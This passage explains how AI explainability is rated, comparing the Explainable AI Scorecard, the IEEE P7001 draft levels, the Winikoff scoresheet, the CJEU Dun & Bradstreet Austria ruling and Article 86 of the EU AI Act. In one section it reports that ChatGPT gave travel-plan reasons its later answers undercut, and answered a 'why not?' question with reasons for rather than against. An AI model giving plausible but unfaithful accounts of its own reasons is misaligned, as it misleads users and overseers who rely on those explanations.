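| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A page that changes its explanations to suit each officer | Part of 7 |

Both scales rank answers to hypothetical questions above reasons, and adaptation above both. The Scorecard's order is supposed to reflect support for sensemaking, whereas the order in the draft P7001 standard reflects how hard each level is to build. According to *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the working group wanted Level 1 to be something that well-designed systems already had or could easily add, and each higher level to require more of designers. When the article appeared, robots that could answer "why?" and "what if?" were still beyond the state of the art, and the draft left Level 5 for end users undefined.

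The IEEE scale has no level for past successes, past failures or diagnoses. It has two levels for general information, which the 2023 Scorecard leaves to user training.

The scale for accident investigators mostly covers record-keeping. In the draft's version for robots, Level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. Level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard and include high-level decisions, and Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. Level 5 adds software for visualising the log. Each level includes the ones below it. In the scale for end users, by contrast, a designer can skip Level 1 by providing an interactive simulation instead of a manual.

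Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scales with a fictional company that designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company specifies Levels 1 and 2 for users, Level 3 for accident investigators and Level 4 for lawyers. The robot doesn't need to answer "why?", because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. A low level can therefore be sensible, and the draft advises designers to base the choice of level on an ethical risk assessment.

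A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches Level 1 for at least one group. Providing a user manual could be enough, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. Its makers should report the levels for every group and the evidence for each.

Unlike the Scorecard, the draft excludes false explanations by counting information as transparent only if it is honest. But an assessor still has to find out whether the information is honest. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* points out that the standard's assessment of the medical system requires answers to "why?" and "what if?" but doesn't cover how the system derives them or how anyone could know that they match its actual reasons.

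### A profile instead of a number

Michael Winikoff, John Thangarajah and Sebastian Rodriguez wrote *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* to supply this missing detail. They also object that the Scorecard gives each system only one number. Their scoresheet has no total, and an assessor fills in seven kinds of information.

| Part of the scoresheet | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts are available |
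| Veracity | Whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what steps ensure it |
| Global information | Whether someone has explained how the system works, and how well |
| Features of local explanations | Whether they are interactive, suit the individual, state the system's confidence, and indicate how far they generalise |
| Concepts | Whether explanations refer to examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences or values |
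| Question types | Which questions about the past, the future and hypothetical cases the system can answer |
| Automation | Whether the system produces explanations itself, helps a person to do so, or leaves the work to a person |

Among the hypothetical questions, "How to be?" asks for a counterfactual and "How to still be?" asks for a semi-factual. The scoresheet has a box for each, whereas the Scorecard puts both at Level 6.

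An assessor can fill in the veracity field by asking the developers how the system generates its explanations or by running tests like those in the previous section. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation of one mentions only features that both share. For example, if the lender tells the refused applicant "You have 25 trades" but approves someone else with 25 trades, the letter can't contain the whole reason.

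Some answers on the scoresheet depend on who needs the explanation. An elderly person with a robot helper needs to know less about how the robot works than the agency that certifies it, so the same manual could earn a tick for the person but not for the agency. Assessors have to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the risks before filling in the scoresheet.

### Six completed scoresheets

Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems.

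| System | Can people rely on the explanations? | What it can explain | Who produces the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending travel activities | No | Many types of question | ChatGPT |
| An image generator for medical scans | Not applicable | How it works in general, but not individual images | Nobody |
| A planner for a service robot | Yes | A broad range of questions | The developers, by hand |
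| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Yes | A range of questions | The system |
| Learning agents that cooperate or compete | Yes | Likely behaviour, rather than one particular run | The system |
| A taxi scheduler that combines planning and learning | Yes for the planner | The planner's decisions, but not the learned actions | People, by hand |

The medical image generator gives a confidence level for each image, such as 0.85, but no reasons. The taxi scheduler is the hardest to summarise because its parts differ so much. Winikoff and colleagues prefer one scoresheet with notes about which part each answer covers. The learning agents were also difficult because their three question types didn't match the scoresheet's wording. For instance, "When do agents do this?" had to count as a form of "How to be?"

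The researchers asked ChatGPT for travel plans for Wellington, New Zealand, and then questioned its choices. It did quite well, though they had expected it to do relatively poorly. For example, when they asked why a one-day plan for a visitor without a car left out the Wairarapa wine region, its answer was that the region was an hour's drive away. They still concluded that people could not rely on ChatGPT's explanations, because the researchers had no information about any steps taken to make the explanations match its actual reasons.

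The published transcripts give further reason for doubt. ChatGPT said it chose a cable car ride over a tour of Parliament partly because the tour might take too much time and planning for a one-day visit. When the researchers asked it to include a Māori cultural evening in the same one-day trip, the new plan suggested a brief Parliament tour as an option. The added interest in culture may explain this suggestion, but it still makes lack of time a less convincing reason for the original choice.

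In another case, the researchers asked ChatGPT why it hadn't recommended a particular gelato shop, and it gave four reasons to go there but none for leaving it out. A tick in the "why not?" box would not show that ChatGPT left the question unanswered, because the box covers only the type of question.

The service robot carries out tasks such as serving hot coffee with sugar. Its planner keeps a log of what the robot did and why. The explanations are reliable because they come directly from the planner, but the developers have to put each one together by hand.

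### The same two systems on the Scorecard

No published study gives Scorecard levels for ChatGPT's travel advice or the service robot, so the scores here are only an exercise in applying the 2023 definitions.

ChatGPT reaches Level 6. The researchers asked whether they could still take the cable car with only half a day, and it said yes, which is a semi-factual about its own recommendation. It also contrasted the cable car with the Parliament tour. In the transcripts, no criticism from the user leads to a better explanation, though a generous rater might argue for Level 7 because users can ask follow-up questions.

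The robot's log contains reasons for its decisions, so the robot reaches Level 4 if the rater counts the log as part of what it presents. A stricter rater might count only what the person waiting for coffee receives, and would then have to score the robot at the null level.

ChatGPT ranks above the robot, at level 6 against level 4, whatever the explanation is for. If the robot spills hot coffee on someone, an investigator would much rather have its log than a fluent account that may be invented. A tourist planning a day out would prefer ChatGPT's quick answers, and a mistaken reason would do little harm. The two scoresheets show this difference, but the levels alone would lead the investigator to choose the wrong system.

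Systems are easier to compare by a single level than by a profile. Any two systems can be ranked or tied by level, and the Scorecard's raters could sort 34 systems into a short table. One profile clearly beats another only if it is at least as good in every field that matters, and often neither will be. The 11 boxes for question types alone allow 2,048 combinations.

More fields also give assessors more to disagree about. Nobody knows how much assessors would disagree, because only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, a limitation they acknowledge. The veracity field is likely to cause disagreement because it offers only "low" and "high" for systems that explain individual decisions. The short rule from the previous section matched most of the lender's decisions but few of its refusals, so one assessor might rate it high and another low.

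Buyers can also use the scoresheet before a system exists. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could use it to specify what a new loan system must explain, and that the scoresheet might even be used to set legal requirements.

### The refused phone contract

European law requires explanations of some automated decisions but doesn't provide a checklist for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what this means for credit assessments.

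The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

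Dun & Bradstreet gave CK her score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company arrived at the score. The company's answer was Level 1 on the Scorecard. The hypothetical applicant would be just as puzzled by a letter saying that trades, risk estimate and burden had equal weight, because it wouldn't show which of them caused the refusal.

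Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the assessment, and the phone operator made the decision. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

A court in Vienna then asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet still had to disclose to CK. The expert's answer included the personal data the company had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. Such a list would be evidence of faithfulness, though it could also reveal data about other people.

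The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. datenschutz-notizen, a German website on data protection, quotes the judgment's requirement that explanations also be "easily accessible".

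If a company believes that some of this information is a trade secret or contains protected data about others, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did.

The table applies the ruling to letters the hypothetical lender might send. The last column is an inference from the press release, and a court could judge a particular letter differently.

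| Letter | Scorecard level | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The three features with their weights | 1 | No, because it doesn't explain how the lender used them |
| Borrowers A, B and C | 3 | No, because the applicant has to guess how the lender used the data |
| The program code for the rule | 4 | No, because most applicants couldn't understand it |
| The three-part rule in plain words, with the applicant's figures | 4 | Probably, if it is the rule that the lender applied |
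| The same rule, used to approximate a neural network | 4 | Doubtful, because the lender didn't apply it |
| "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you" | 6 | Probably not on its own, because it leaves out the other two features |

No Scorecard level guarantees a sufficient explanation. Level 4 has the most suitable content, but three letters at that level could each be judged differently. The counterfactual ranks higher but would probably fail, although it would be a useful addition to the plain rule. The ruling also requires explanations to be faithful and intelligible, and the Scorecard measures neither. The press release mentions no duty to diagnose mistakes, so a Level 5 letter like the one about the boiler would go further than it requires.

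Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

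Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer followed the system's advice. The letter might explain that the system recommended refusal and that the officer checked only the applicant's identity before agreeing. This would matter to anyone challenging the decision, but no Scorecard level covers it. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Whether applicants can use it yet may depend on the timetable for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which lawmakers have changed since passing the Act in 2024.

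### No agreed measure of quality

IEEE 7001 and the scoresheet mostly record what kinds of explanation are available, and there is no accepted standard for measuring how good those explanations are. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies from a search in April 2025 and found neither a formal standard nor one that researchers follow in practice. Researchers choose measures that suit their own systems, and many prefer scores a computer can calculate because testing explanations on people is slow and expensive.

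Beyer and colleagues also propose a new scale for systems that explain themselves, in which each level includes those below it.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | It gives no explanation that meets the review's definition |
| 1 | It has an explanation that people can access while it runs |
| 2 | It recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | It can tailor explanations to different groups |
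| 4 | It adapts explanations to specific needs and expands on them when asked |
| 5 | It can explain all its behaviour, including what it would do in hypothetical cases |

Only 24 of the studies fit the review's definition of self-explainability. According to its table, five of these reach Level 2 and eight reach only Level 1. The other 11 are concepts, rated at levels their designers have not yet achieved. The scoring contains an error, as it did in the Scorecard trial. The text names one concept as the only one to reach Level 4, but the table lists that concept at Level 3 and a different one at Level 4.

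The new scale ranks some systems very differently from the Scorecard. Beyer and colleagues don't accept a heat map as an explanation, because the user still has to work out how the highlighted parts led to the result. A system that offers only heat maps therefore stays at Level 0. A system that gives explanations only on request can reach Level 1 at most. ChatGPT, as the researchers used it in Wellington, would fall under this limit, although it reaches Level 6 on the Scorecard. The lender's computer could reach Level 2 by automatically sending "Refused, because 68 is above 63" with every refusal. It would then rank above ChatGPT on this scale but below it on the Scorecard.
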